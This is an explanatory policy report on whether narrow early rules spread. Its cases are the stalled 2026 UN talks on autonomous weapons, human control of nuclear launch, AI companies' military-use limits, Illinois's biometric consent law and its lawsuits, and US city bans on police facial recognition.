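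The voluntary commitments may also be losing ground among powerful states. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed the document from a 2024 military AI summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and the United States and China declined.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

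Support for negotiations had been growing quickly among the convention's members. In September 2025, 42 governments, about a third of the membership, declared a draft by the expert group's Dutch chair a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That looks like the acceleration Finnemore and Sikkink would predict, though accepting a draft as a basis for negotiations is a much smaller step than adopting a norm. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in early September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. That agreement removed part of one of Crootof's obstacles.

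The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their seventh review conference. In a video message quoted in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's figure of more than 100 states pressing for new law.

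The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the fullest account of what followed, describes how the majority made one concession after another in the hope of winning over both countries. Its author, Magnus Løvold, favours a treaty.

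| When | Proposal before the conference |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly codifies existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
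| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions allowing any negotiations. The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only at the end of that work whether the instrument should be legally binding.

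Under the new mandate, the experts are to produce an instrument, whereas under the 2023 mandate they were only to "consider and formulate" elements of one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. But both mandates leave the instrument's legal status open and let any member block agreement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

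This conference fits the selection effect well. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that a majority wanted a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The laser ban had passed under the same consensus rule after the United States dropped its opposition to banning a weapon it could do without.

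In the UN General Assembly, where no government has a veto, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for one without wanting a treaty, which helps explain why the number is so much higher than 98. The votes of the critical states are more informative. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution.

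Campaigners could now negotiate elsewhere without the states that object, as happened with the mine and cluster munitions bans. They have more supporters than Norway did when it began talks with 46 governments. Such a treaty would probably cover few of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons, at least at first. It might still stigmatise the weapons, but the recent history of cluster munitions gives little reason to expect stigma to restrain a government at war.

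### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree on one very narrow case, human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. With China included, four of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some version of the commitment by the end of that year. The Seoul summit document also contained it, but most of the governments that endorsed the document have no nuclear weapons.

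China agreed to a narrower promise. The 2022 wording covers systems that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, such as software that warns of an incoming attack. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so it leaves each country free to use AI in warning and planning, where a false alarm could do most to mislead a president. In 2025 more than 100 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

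The commitment to human control over nuclear launches has not spread to other weapons either. In February 2023 the American government included it in a proposed declaration on responsible military use of AI, but the revised version that other governments began endorsing that November omitted it. The American government was also refusing a binding rule on autonomy in conventional weapons, and saw no contradiction. Nuclear launches are rare, and heads of government have strong reason to keep the decision for themselves, whereas an air defence crew facing a salvo of missiles has reason to delegate decisions to a machine. The nuclear commitment is therefore a weak basis for a rule on conventional weapons, which would require governments to give up much more.

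### The companies' own bans

AI companies have adopted narrow bans too, and most of the early ones did not last. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. Both changes came as the market for military AI grew.

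Anthropic kept two narrower limits. It supplied its Claude models to the American military for intelligence analysis, planning and other work, but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. That spring a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

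Unlike most of the governments that renounced weapons they did not want, Anthropic held to its limits even though it lost a major customer by doing so. It is less clear that the limits spread. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had the same two concerns. But its published wording barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive calls for appropriate human judgment and does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI therefore adopted Anthropic's language but let the government decide when the limit on autonomous weapons applied.

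Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons may not be permanent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough to power them, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The delegates who renounced bombing from balloons in 1899 also objected to a technical shortcoming, which better aircraft soon removed.

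## Biometric consent laws since 2008

Around 2007, some Illinois shoppers could pay for groceries by scanning a finger, using a system run by Pay By Touch, a San Francisco company. When the company went bankrupt, it was unclear who would get the fingerprints. The Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned for a law, and in 2008 state legislators passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act with no votes against it.

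The act mostly requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or voice that can identify someone. This condition makes it a different kind of early narrow rule from the weapons bans, and it has had 18 years to spread.

### What the act requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a signed release. The company must destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met, and no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company. The act's one outright ban is on selling or otherwise profiting from the data.

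The legislators gave a general reason for the rule, which was that people can change a stolen social security number, but a person whose biometric data is stolen "has no recourse". They also wrote that nobody fully knew what the technology would lead to.

The act's strongest part is the right to sue. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that people can sue without showing that the violation harmed them, in a case about a teenager's thumbprint at a Six Flags amusement park. Few lawyers would take a case for $1,000, but a class action for a million people could be worth $1 billion.

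The act exempts government agencies and their contractors, financial institutions subject to federal privacy rules, and data collected from patients in health care. Those exemptions covered many of the organisations most likely to want biometric data in 2008, and few other companies yet had anything to lose, which probably explains the unanimous vote.

### Faces and voices

Hardly anyone used the act until 2015, when Illinois residents sued Facebook over a feature that suggested whom to tag in a photo. Facebook had measured the faces in users' pictures to build a template of each person. Facebook pointed out that the act excludes photographs, but the courts let the case proceed, reasoning that a measurement taken from a photograph can still be a scan of face geometry. Clearview AI, which built a search engine for faces, later raised the same defence, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview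 AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of AI lawsuits.

| Defendant | Claim | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Made face templates from users' photos | Settled, 2021 | $650 million |
| Google | Grouped pictures in Google Photos by face | Settled, 2022 | $100 million |
| BNSF Railway | Scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at rail yards | Jury found for the drivers in 2022, then the parties settled | $228 million verdict, $75 million settlement |
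| Whole Foods | Made voiceprints of warehouse workers | Settled, 2023 | About $300,000 |
| White Castle | Scanned restaurant workers' fingerprints | Settled, 2024 | $9.4 million |
| Clearview AI, sued by the ACLU | Made faceprints from photos on public websites | Settled, 2022 | No damages, but limits on its customers |
| Clearview AI, class action | The same | Appeals court threw out the settlement, 2026 | A 23% stake in the company |
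| Apple | Scanned faces in the iPhone's Photos app | Still before the courts in August 2026 | Up to $32.5 billion at stake |

The Clearview cases concerned the use least like the finger scanners of 2008. Clearview had copied billions of photos from social media and other websites, and a customer could upload a stranger's picture and get back other photos of that person with links to their sources. Clearview's 2022 settlement, described in the ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, bars it from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. Clearview also agreed to keep the database from Illinois police for five years, although the Illinois act exempts government contractors.

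That settlement restricted Clearview less than it seems to. The company had told a court in 2020 that it was cancelling its private accounts, so it gave up customers it had already decided to drop. Police and federal agencies outside Illinois could keep using the database, and they still do.

The class action against Clearview sought money for people across the country. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered a stake in its future value instead of cash. An Illinois resident would have received ten shares of that stake, a resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and anyone else one. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the deal because nobody had represented the people who stood to get one share. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Hamilton (2026) also explains that the Illinois act could not have supported a nationwide court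 order because only Illinois residents had claims under it, so the limits on Clearview apply across the country only because the company agreed to them.

Companies that analyse voices face similar claims. In December 2025 an Illinois resident sued Fireflies.ai, whose software joins video calls and transcribes them. The plaintiff had never opened an account but had attended a meeting where someone else was using the software, and alleged that Fireflies had made a voiceprint without asking. A plain recording is not a voiceprint, but transcription software often has to tell speakers apart to label who said what. The act doesn't define "voiceprint", so courts will have to decide whether telling voices apart is enough or whether the software must be able to identify the speaker.

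People have also sued over tools that let shoppers try on glasses or make-up on screen. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action over photos that users upload to the Grok chatbot for editing. Some claims fail. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung, whose phones, like Apple's, sort pictures by face, because the users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*).

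Illinois did not need a new law to cover face tagging or chatbots. Its 2008 act regulates a kind of measurement, whatever the product, so it applied as soon as companies took that measurement. The blinding laser protocol, by contrast, is limited to weapons "specifically designed" to blind, and it has never covered another laser. The Illinois act's wide reach therefore comes from its wording, which makes it weaker evidence that one rule leads to another. The wording also covered thousands of ordinary employers with fingerprint time clocks, which earned the act many opponents.

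### Few copies, and weaker ones

In June 2026, only Illinois, Texas and Washington had laws devoted to biometric privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). Texas probably should not count as having followed Illinois's 2008 law. Lawyers usually date the Texas law to 2009, when the current version took effect, but the Texas legislature had approved the core of the text by 2007. The Illinois and Texas laws list the same body measurements in almost the same words, so if either state borrowed from the other, Illinois borrowed from Texas.

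Washington passed its law in 2017. Like Texas's law, it requires companies to get consent but lets only the state attorney general enforce the rule, as Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026) explains. Washington's law excludes data generated from photographs, video and audio recordings, which leaves out most face tagging. Alaska, Connecticut, Montana and New Hampshire considered biometric bills the same year but passed none. New York legislators have repeatedly introduced a bill with the same damages as Illinois's law, but it has not passed. A similar bill in the US Senate in 2020 never came to a vote.

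Two later laws came closer to the Illinois model. In 2023 Washington passed a health privacy law that covers biometric data and lets individuals sue, but they must show an injury to their business or property, and the law does not set a fixed amount of damages. Colorado amended its general privacy law in 2024, and Reed Smith's *2025 biometric data compliance updates* calls the result a "copy-cat version" of the Illinois act with stricter requirements. Colorado's version applies to any company that uses its employees' biometric data, but it does not let employees sue.

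A weaker form of the consent rule has spread much more widely. By June 2026, 24 states had general privacy laws, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), and most of these laws treat biometric data as sensitive information that a company needs permission to use. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined the list in 2026. It's doubtful that Illinois caused this rapid adoption, because European data protection law has treated biometric data as a special category since 2018, and most of the American laws follow a template that Virginia adopted in 2021.

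That template usually leaves out the right to sue. Biometric Update's *US states keep whacking at biometric privacy laws* lists the right among businesses' main complaints about the Illinois act. Illinois legislators voted before any company knew what the right would cost, but by the time other states took up the subject, their business lobbies could cite the settlements. In 2024 Vermont's governor vetoed a general privacy bill and gave its right to sue as a reason. West Virginia legislators proposed a privacy bill with such a right in early 2026, according to DLA Piper's *U.S. Privacy Laws Legislative Update* (2026), but their state was not among the four that passed laws. Volokh's warning about gun registration applies here, since the first rule energised opponents of a second.

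Business groups argue that fixed damages bear no relation to harm and mainly enrich lawyers. Supporters reply that an attorney general has limited staff and many other priorities. Texas provides some evidence for this, because its attorney general did not bring a case under the state's biometric law until February 2022, about 13 years after the law took effect. That case challenged Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the same photo tagging feature as the Illinois class action, which had settled a year earlier.

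But the Texas case also shows that a law without private lawsuits can lead to large payments once officials enforce it. Texas law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice the Illinois settlement. Google paid $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle several Texas privacy claims, including one over faceprints and voiceprints (MediaPost's *Meta Eyes Controversial Facial Recognition For Smart Glasses*). The timing suggests that Illinois influenced other states more through its enforcement than through its statute. Private lawyers in Illinois tested the legal theory and showed that a large company would pay, and Texas then enforced a law it already had but had left unused.

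### The 2024 cut in damages

Illinois itself later weakened the right to sue. In 2023 its Supreme Court held, in a suit against the hamburger chain White Castle, that a company breaks the law every time it scans a person without consent. A worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year is scanned 500 times, which comes to $500,000 in damages at the lower rate of $1,000 per scan. White Castle estimated that its own liability, for about 9,500 workers, could exceed $17 billion. The judges suggested that the legislature address the size of the potential damages.

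In August 2024 the state amended the act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits only one violation. The worker could now recover $1,000 for those scans instead of $500,000. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment did not change the duty to get consent or the right to sue, which had survived earlier attempts to restrict it. Durkin's *HB5374* of 2020, for example, would have required people to give a company 30 days' written notice before suing.

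On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against the Union Pacific railway that the lower damages also apply to lawsuits already pending when the amendment passed. It reasoned that legislators had changed only the remedy, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). A federal court's reading of state law does not bind state courts, but lawyers still expect the decision to reduce settlements (Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026)).

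Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* notes that the decision may also require federal courts to recheck whether they have jurisdiction. A person who sues alone under state law generally needs a claim above $75,000 to be in federal court. One violation cannot reach that amount, though 500 easily would. Some plaintiffs may therefore end up back in state court, where judges could read the amendment differently.

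The amendment has mostly helped employers, who scan the same people many times. It does much less for a technology company that scans millions of people, because damages still grow with the number of people. In August 2026 Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reported that an appeals court had refused to hear Apple's challenge to the class action over its Photos app. The $32.5 billion at stake is $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. Employers still face class actions too. In October 2026 a judge let one by potentially thousands of truck drivers proceed against Union Pacific over fingerprint scans, according to Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*.

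### Features withdrawn everywhere, and features withheld in some places

A state law can change a product far beyond the state's borders. In November 2021 Facebook shut down face recognition for tagging worldwide, although more than a third of its daily users had opted in. It said it would delete more than a billion face templates.

It is harder to say how far Illinois was responsible for the shutdown. *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021), the company's announcement, cites "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It doesn't mention Illinois or the $650 million that Facebook had agreed to pay there. A company has little reason to credit a lawsuit, and the shutdown came nine months after the settlement's final approval. But Facebook was also under pressure from a 2019 federal settlement, which required it to get explicit consent for new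 uses of face recognition. The Illinois case was probably one cause among several.

The shutdown has not become a lasting general rule, even within Meta. Pesenti did not rule out uses such as unlocking an account. In 2024 Meta began testing face recognition to catch scam advertisements and restore locked accounts, but not in Illinois or Texas. In June 2026 WIRED found face recognition code for Meta's smart glasses in an app on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later (Constantin 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The Texas attorney general had begun investigating the glasses the month before, and more than 70 advocacy groups had warned Meta against the feature. Quintin and Alajaji (2026, *VICTORY*) credit the public outcry for the removal. Meta said it had shipped nothing to consumers and had made no final decision.

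Other companies sell a feature wherever they think it is safe. Sony never sold Aibo, a robot dog that recognises its owner's face, in Illinois. Amazon's Ring doorbells can now identify visitors by their faces, but Ring's help page *Familiar Faces* lists four places where the feature is unavailable "due to specific legislation": Illinois, Texas, Quebec and the city of Portland, Oregon, which bans some private uses of face recognition. Wyze camera users report the same four exclusions in *Friendly Faces*, a thread on the company's forum.

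The digital rights group EFF argues that Ring's decision not to offer the feature in Illinois and Texas strongly suggests that it could not survive legal scrutiny there. Ring may simply want to avoid the expense of a legal challenge. Still, it is hard to see how a doorbell could comply with the Illinois act, because the camera's owner can agree to the scan but a delivery driver walking up to the door has not signed anything. When a company has no practical way to ask for consent, requiring consent has the same effect as a ban.

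Ring's list is also a rough guide to which laws a company fears. Laws requiring consent before companies process sensitive data have spread to about 16 states, but Ring turned the feature off only where it faced a specific ban, private lawsuits or large penalties. Asked about those 16 states and Washington, Ring (2025) said it expects customers to follow the law and reminds them in the app, which in effect leaves the legal duty to the homeowner. The feature remains available in Washington, whose biometric law excludes data taken from video, and in Colorado, where individuals cannot sue.

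### Illinois's later AI laws

Illinois has since passed several laws on particular uses of AI. If the 2008 act made the state's legislators more willing to regulate similar technology, the effect should appear in these laws.

| Law | In force | What it does | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | 2020 | Employers must explain and get consent before AI analyses a job applicant's video interview | The act names no enforcer and gives applicants no express right to sue |
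| Amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act | 2026 | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when they use it in employment decisions | The state's civil rights agency, and individuals after they file a complaint with it |
| Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | 2025 | Bans AI from providing therapy, but lets licensed therapists use it for support tasks | The state's licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 |

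The video interview law resembles the 2008 act most closely. Both require notice and consent, and software that judges an applicant's expressions has to analyse the face. But Maryland, which had never had a law like the 2008 act, passed a similar rule in 2020 requiring consent before employers use facial recognition in job interviews. New vendors were selling such software to employers in both states, and that alone may explain the two interview laws.

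The hiring law developed from discrimination law. Legislators added it to the state's Human Rights Act, and it mainly addresses unfair treatment of groups by software, without requiring consent. In the same session, legislators created this duty for employers who use AI and cut damages under the older biometric law. The governor signed the hiring law a week after signing the cut.

The therapy law came from a separate campaign in which the state's association of social workers was prominent. Its supporters worried that chatbots would give dangerous advice to people in distress and that companies would pass them off as therapists. But one clause resembles the 2008 act in requiring a client's written consent before a therapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session. Nevada and Utah also passed laws on mental health chatbots in 2025, though neither state had a biometric law like Illinois's.

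The three later laws look more like separate responses to new products than results of the 2008 act. None of them uses the act's fixed damages, and each has close counterparts in states that never passed a similar act. The 2008 act may still have given Illinois legislators some confidence that a state could regulate technology companies and withstand the complaints.

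## City and state bans on police facial recognition, 2019 to 2026

The Illinois act exempts government agencies, so it does not stop the police from using facial recognition. An officer typically uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces from a database of mugshots or other photos. The officer then decides which of them, if any, is the right person. In 2019 some American cities began to ban their police from using this software.

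### What San Francisco banned

San Francisco passed the first of these bans in May 2019, when its Board of Supervisors voted eight to one that no city department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology, or any information obtained from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) notes that the ordinance does not apply to private companies. The city's airport and port were also exempt, and the police could still use footage from private cameras, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*.

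Supporters gave two main reasons for such bans. The first was that the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others, and a mistake could put an innocent person in jail. The best-known evidence came after San Francisco's vote, when a December 2019 federal study found that most of the systems it tested misidentified Black and Asian faces much more often than white ones. The second was that police could use the software to track people constantly. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who proposed San Francisco's ban, said, "We can have good policing without being a police state."

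EFF relies on the second reason when it argues that police should not have even a perfectly accurate system, because they would be tempted to fly a drone over a protest and identify the crowd. Other cities put more weight on errors. The council of Jackson, Mississippi, wrote that the technology had been shown to "programmatically misidentify people of color, women, and children".

### Seven bans, then twelve, then almost none

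The campaign group Fight for the Future counted 21 local governments, plus Vermont, that had at some point banned police use of facial recognition by March 2023, according to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*. The table names 21 that appear in EFF's list or in press reports, and adds Anchorage, which voted a month later.

| Year | New local bans | State bans and moratoriums | State conditions on use (examples) | Bans that ended |
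|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7: San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda in California; Somerville, Brookline and Northampton in Massachusetts | California, on body cameras, for three years | | |
| 2020 | 12: Cambridge, Boston, Springfield and Easthampton in Massachusetts; Santa Cruz, Austin, Jackson, Pittsburgh, Madison, New Orleans; Portland in Maine and Portland in Oregon | Vermont | Massachusetts | |
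| 2021 | 2: Minneapolis; King County, Washington | Virginia, for local and campus police | Maine | |
| 2022 | 0 | | Colorado | Virginia, New Orleans |
| 2023 | 1: Anchorage | | Montana | California |
| 2024 | 0 | | Maryland, Utah | |

Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* gives a slightly different count of roughly 18 bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in the next two years. That count omits Anchorage, whose assembly voted 10 to 1 for a near-total ban in April 2023. The ban has a wide exemption for investigations that involve several agencies, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Vermont's ban also has an exception, which lets police use the software for some serious crimes.

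By any of these counts, adoption peaked in 2020 and had almost stopped by 2022. The 22 local governments are about a tenth of one percent of the country's municipalities. In the spring of 2021, many more still seemed likely to follow. Legislators in about 20 state capitals were debating bans, limits or reporting rules, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021).

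States kept adopting weaker rules after the bans stopped spreading. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted a dozen states with limits on police use in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. Seven of the 15 forbid police to arrest someone based on a match alone. Six allow searches only for serious crimes, and four require a warrant or some other court order or finding of probable cause. Counts of states with such laws range from 13 to 23, depending on which laws are included. The lowest figure comes from the *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) by the Security Industry Association, a trade association for security companies.

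The city bans may have contributed to these rules in Massachusetts, where seven cities had bans and the ACLU was campaigning for a statewide one. Governor Charlie Baker insisted on exceptions before signing a state restriction, and the final law set conditions on police use. But Montana and Utah, the first states to require a warrant, had no city bans. Conditions are also easier for police to accept. Laperruque, who supports warrants, argues that requiring them would cause police little trouble, because a picture of someone committing a crime already supplies probable cause.

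### Did cities copy their neighbours?

The first eight cities to ban police use of facial recognition were all in California or Massachusetts, and those two states account for 12 of the 21 local bans passed by 2021. This suggests that neighbouring cities influenced each other. Nobody appears to have published a statistical study of which cities adopted bans or whether a nearby ban made adoption more likely, so the evidence is limited to these counts and what campaigners said they were doing.

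Campaigners copied the bans from place to place on purpose. Brian Hofer, who campaigned for the California bans, told The Daily Beast that activists test ideas in Oakland "and see if we can spread it to other jurisdictions". Thirteen cities already had a law, written in part by the ACLU, that required the council to approve any purchase of surveillance equipment. The facial recognition ban was only five sentences in a 12-page law of this kind, so it was easy to add. In Massachusetts, the ACLU began a statewide campaign in June 2019, and three Boston suburbs had bans by January 2020, according to StateScoop. EFF found that many ordinances also use Boston's definition of "face surveillance".

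This is good evidence that the ban spread through an organised campaign. It doesn't show that one city's ban persuaded the next to pass one, because cities in the same region also shared campaigners, politics and often the approval law. Of the five Bay Area cities The Daily Beast named as having that law, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley banned facial recognition, while Davis and Palo Alto are not on the lists of bans. That is far above the national rate, but shared politics could explain it too.

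Protest over policing could have produced the wave of bans, which peaked in 2020, even if no city had followed another's example. In June 2020, a month after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, the *New York Times* reported the first known false arrest linked to facial recognition. Austin banned the technology that same month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Chris Harris of the Austin Justice Coalition recalled that "the outcry was so great in that moment". Protest would also explain why the wave ended when public attention turned to crime. With only 22 bans, even a careful statistical study might not be able to separate the effect of protest from the influence of cities on one another.

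### Virginia, New Orleans and California change course

Virginia's ban lasted a year. Lashrecse Aird, a state delegate, reportedly proposed it after learning that police in Norfolk had used the software without the knowledge of the mayor or most of the council. Ryan McDougle, a state senator, made the ban stricter to prevent harm while legislators worked out more detailed rules. Another legislator called it a "timeout". The stricter limits surprised local forces that were used to the software. Senator Scott Surovell, who sponsored the replacement law, said legislators had not vetted McDougle's amendments properly. A loophole in the ban let the state police keep using the technology for local forces.

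The Virginia law that took effect in July 2022 lets police use facial recognition to identify anyone they reasonably suspect of involvement in a crime, as well as victims, witnesses and unidentified bodies. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* reports that the law still prohibits real-time surveillance. Police may use only software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has rated at least 98% accurate across races and genders. Surovell argued that many wrongful arrests involved older versions of the technology. Critics replied that NIST's ratings came from clear, well-lit photographs, and that the software makes many more errors on the blurry stills police often have.

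New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and repealed most of the ban in July 2022. Violent crime had risen, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell called the software a "force-multiplying tool". Councillor Lesli Harris told supporters of the repeal that they had "no data" that it "actually works", according to Coda Story. Police may now use it to investigate any of 47 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. A state intelligence centre runs the searches, and a match can supply a lead but cannot justify an arrest. The city considered requiring a judge's approval for each search, but the judges declined, saying they did not understand the technology well enough.

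The first results supported Harris. Between October 2022 and July 2023, New Orleans police made 15 requests, 14 to identify Black men and one to identify a Black woman. One request broke the rules and another became unnecessary, which left 13 searches. These produced possible names in five cases, two of which were bad matches, and led to no arrests. The police department, however, told Governing that officers had obtained an arrest or a warrant in two cases, using other evidence. Thirteen searches are too few to show whether the software works, but police were, officially at least, using a tool the city had wanted back to fight a crime wave only about once every three weeks.

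California's limit covered only facial recognition on police body cameras. Phil Ting, the assembly member who co-sponsored it, wanted it to last longer, but his colleagues would not accept more than three years. A bill to renew it failed by two votes, and it expired in January 2023. Ting then decided that no ban could pass and proposed a bill that would permit police use with restrictions. The ACLU, which had worked with him on the original limit, opposed the new bill and backed another that would have banned the technology on body cameras until 2034. Two years after the limit expired, neither bill had become law. The expiry date made the limit harder to keep, because its supporters had to win a second vote.

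Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* attributed the reversals to crime and to more lobbying by developers. Another factor is that the three governments had adopted their bans at least partly as pauses, and New Orleans had set a two-year limit. Most of the other city bans had no time limit and remain law, though often in places where police had little to give up. Ben Ewen-Campen, who sponsored Somerville's ban, described it as a pre-emptive move made while the technology was still spreading. In Virginia, by contrast, some police forces had the software before the ban and wanted it back.

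### Bans or conditions?

Supporters of police use say the software finds suspects and missing people faster and can help clear the innocent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that bans are rarely necessary because governments can require training, record-keeping and limits on data. Surovell thinks the discomfort will pass, and compares it to the reaction when police first used radar to catch speeding drivers. Radar measures a car's speed without identifying the driver, so it is a poor comparison for a tool that could be used to track a person around a city.

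Adam Schwartz of EFF replies that no safeguards can make facial recognition safe, because police will break the rules or find ways around them, and because narrow permissions tend to widen. Schwartz's example is DNA, which police first collected only from people convicted of the worst crimes and now also take from people arrested for misdemeanours. There is some support for the claim about widening permissions in New Orleans, where a police spokeswoman said the department hoped eventually to use facial recognition for other major crimes, such as identity theft. If permissions spread in this way, repealing a ban could have wider effects than the ban did.

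Ewen-Campen accepted that the software might be useful in serious emergencies and that the public might come to agree. He worried that such cases would become "the thin edge of a wedge" for watching everyone in public. Legislators who share that worry may ban the software rather than set conditions on its use, even if they think some uses are harmless.

### How police worked around the bans

A city can ban its police from owning facial recognition software but still leave them able to use results from other organisations. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found that in six cities, including Boston and Pittsburgh, officials acknowledged loopholes that might let officers use matches from state or federal agencies or from businesses. Officials and campaigners sometimes disagreed about what a ban allowed. Northampton's police chief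 thought the department could use outside results, while an ACLU lawyer said the ordinance contained no such exemption. When Pittsburgh passed its ban, councillor Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the city's police could already use the technology through the state.

San Francisco and Austin have stricter bans, which cover information obtained from facial recognition as well as the software itself. In an investigation for the *Washington Post*, MacMillan (2024) found that officers in both cities had still asked other forces to run searches for them.

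| | San Francisco | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the ban | 2019 | 2020 |
| Known outside searches | At least 5, in 2020 and 2021 | At least 13, from May 2022 to January 2024 |
| Who ran them | Daly City police and a regional intelligence centre | Police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview account |
| Result | No matches | Several apparent matches, and charges against at least one person |
| Official response | The department said the requests broke the law, but faced no consequences | The department said it had not authorised the searches, and began a review |

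Officers did not always have to ask another force to run a search. In seven of the Austin cases, it was unclear whether anyone had explicitly requested one. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said the city's police commonly circulated pictures of suspects and let other forces run searches if they chose. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In 2020, however, an intelligence centre had responded to one such bulletin with a name obtained through facial recognition. The police said officers had recognised the suspect on their own.

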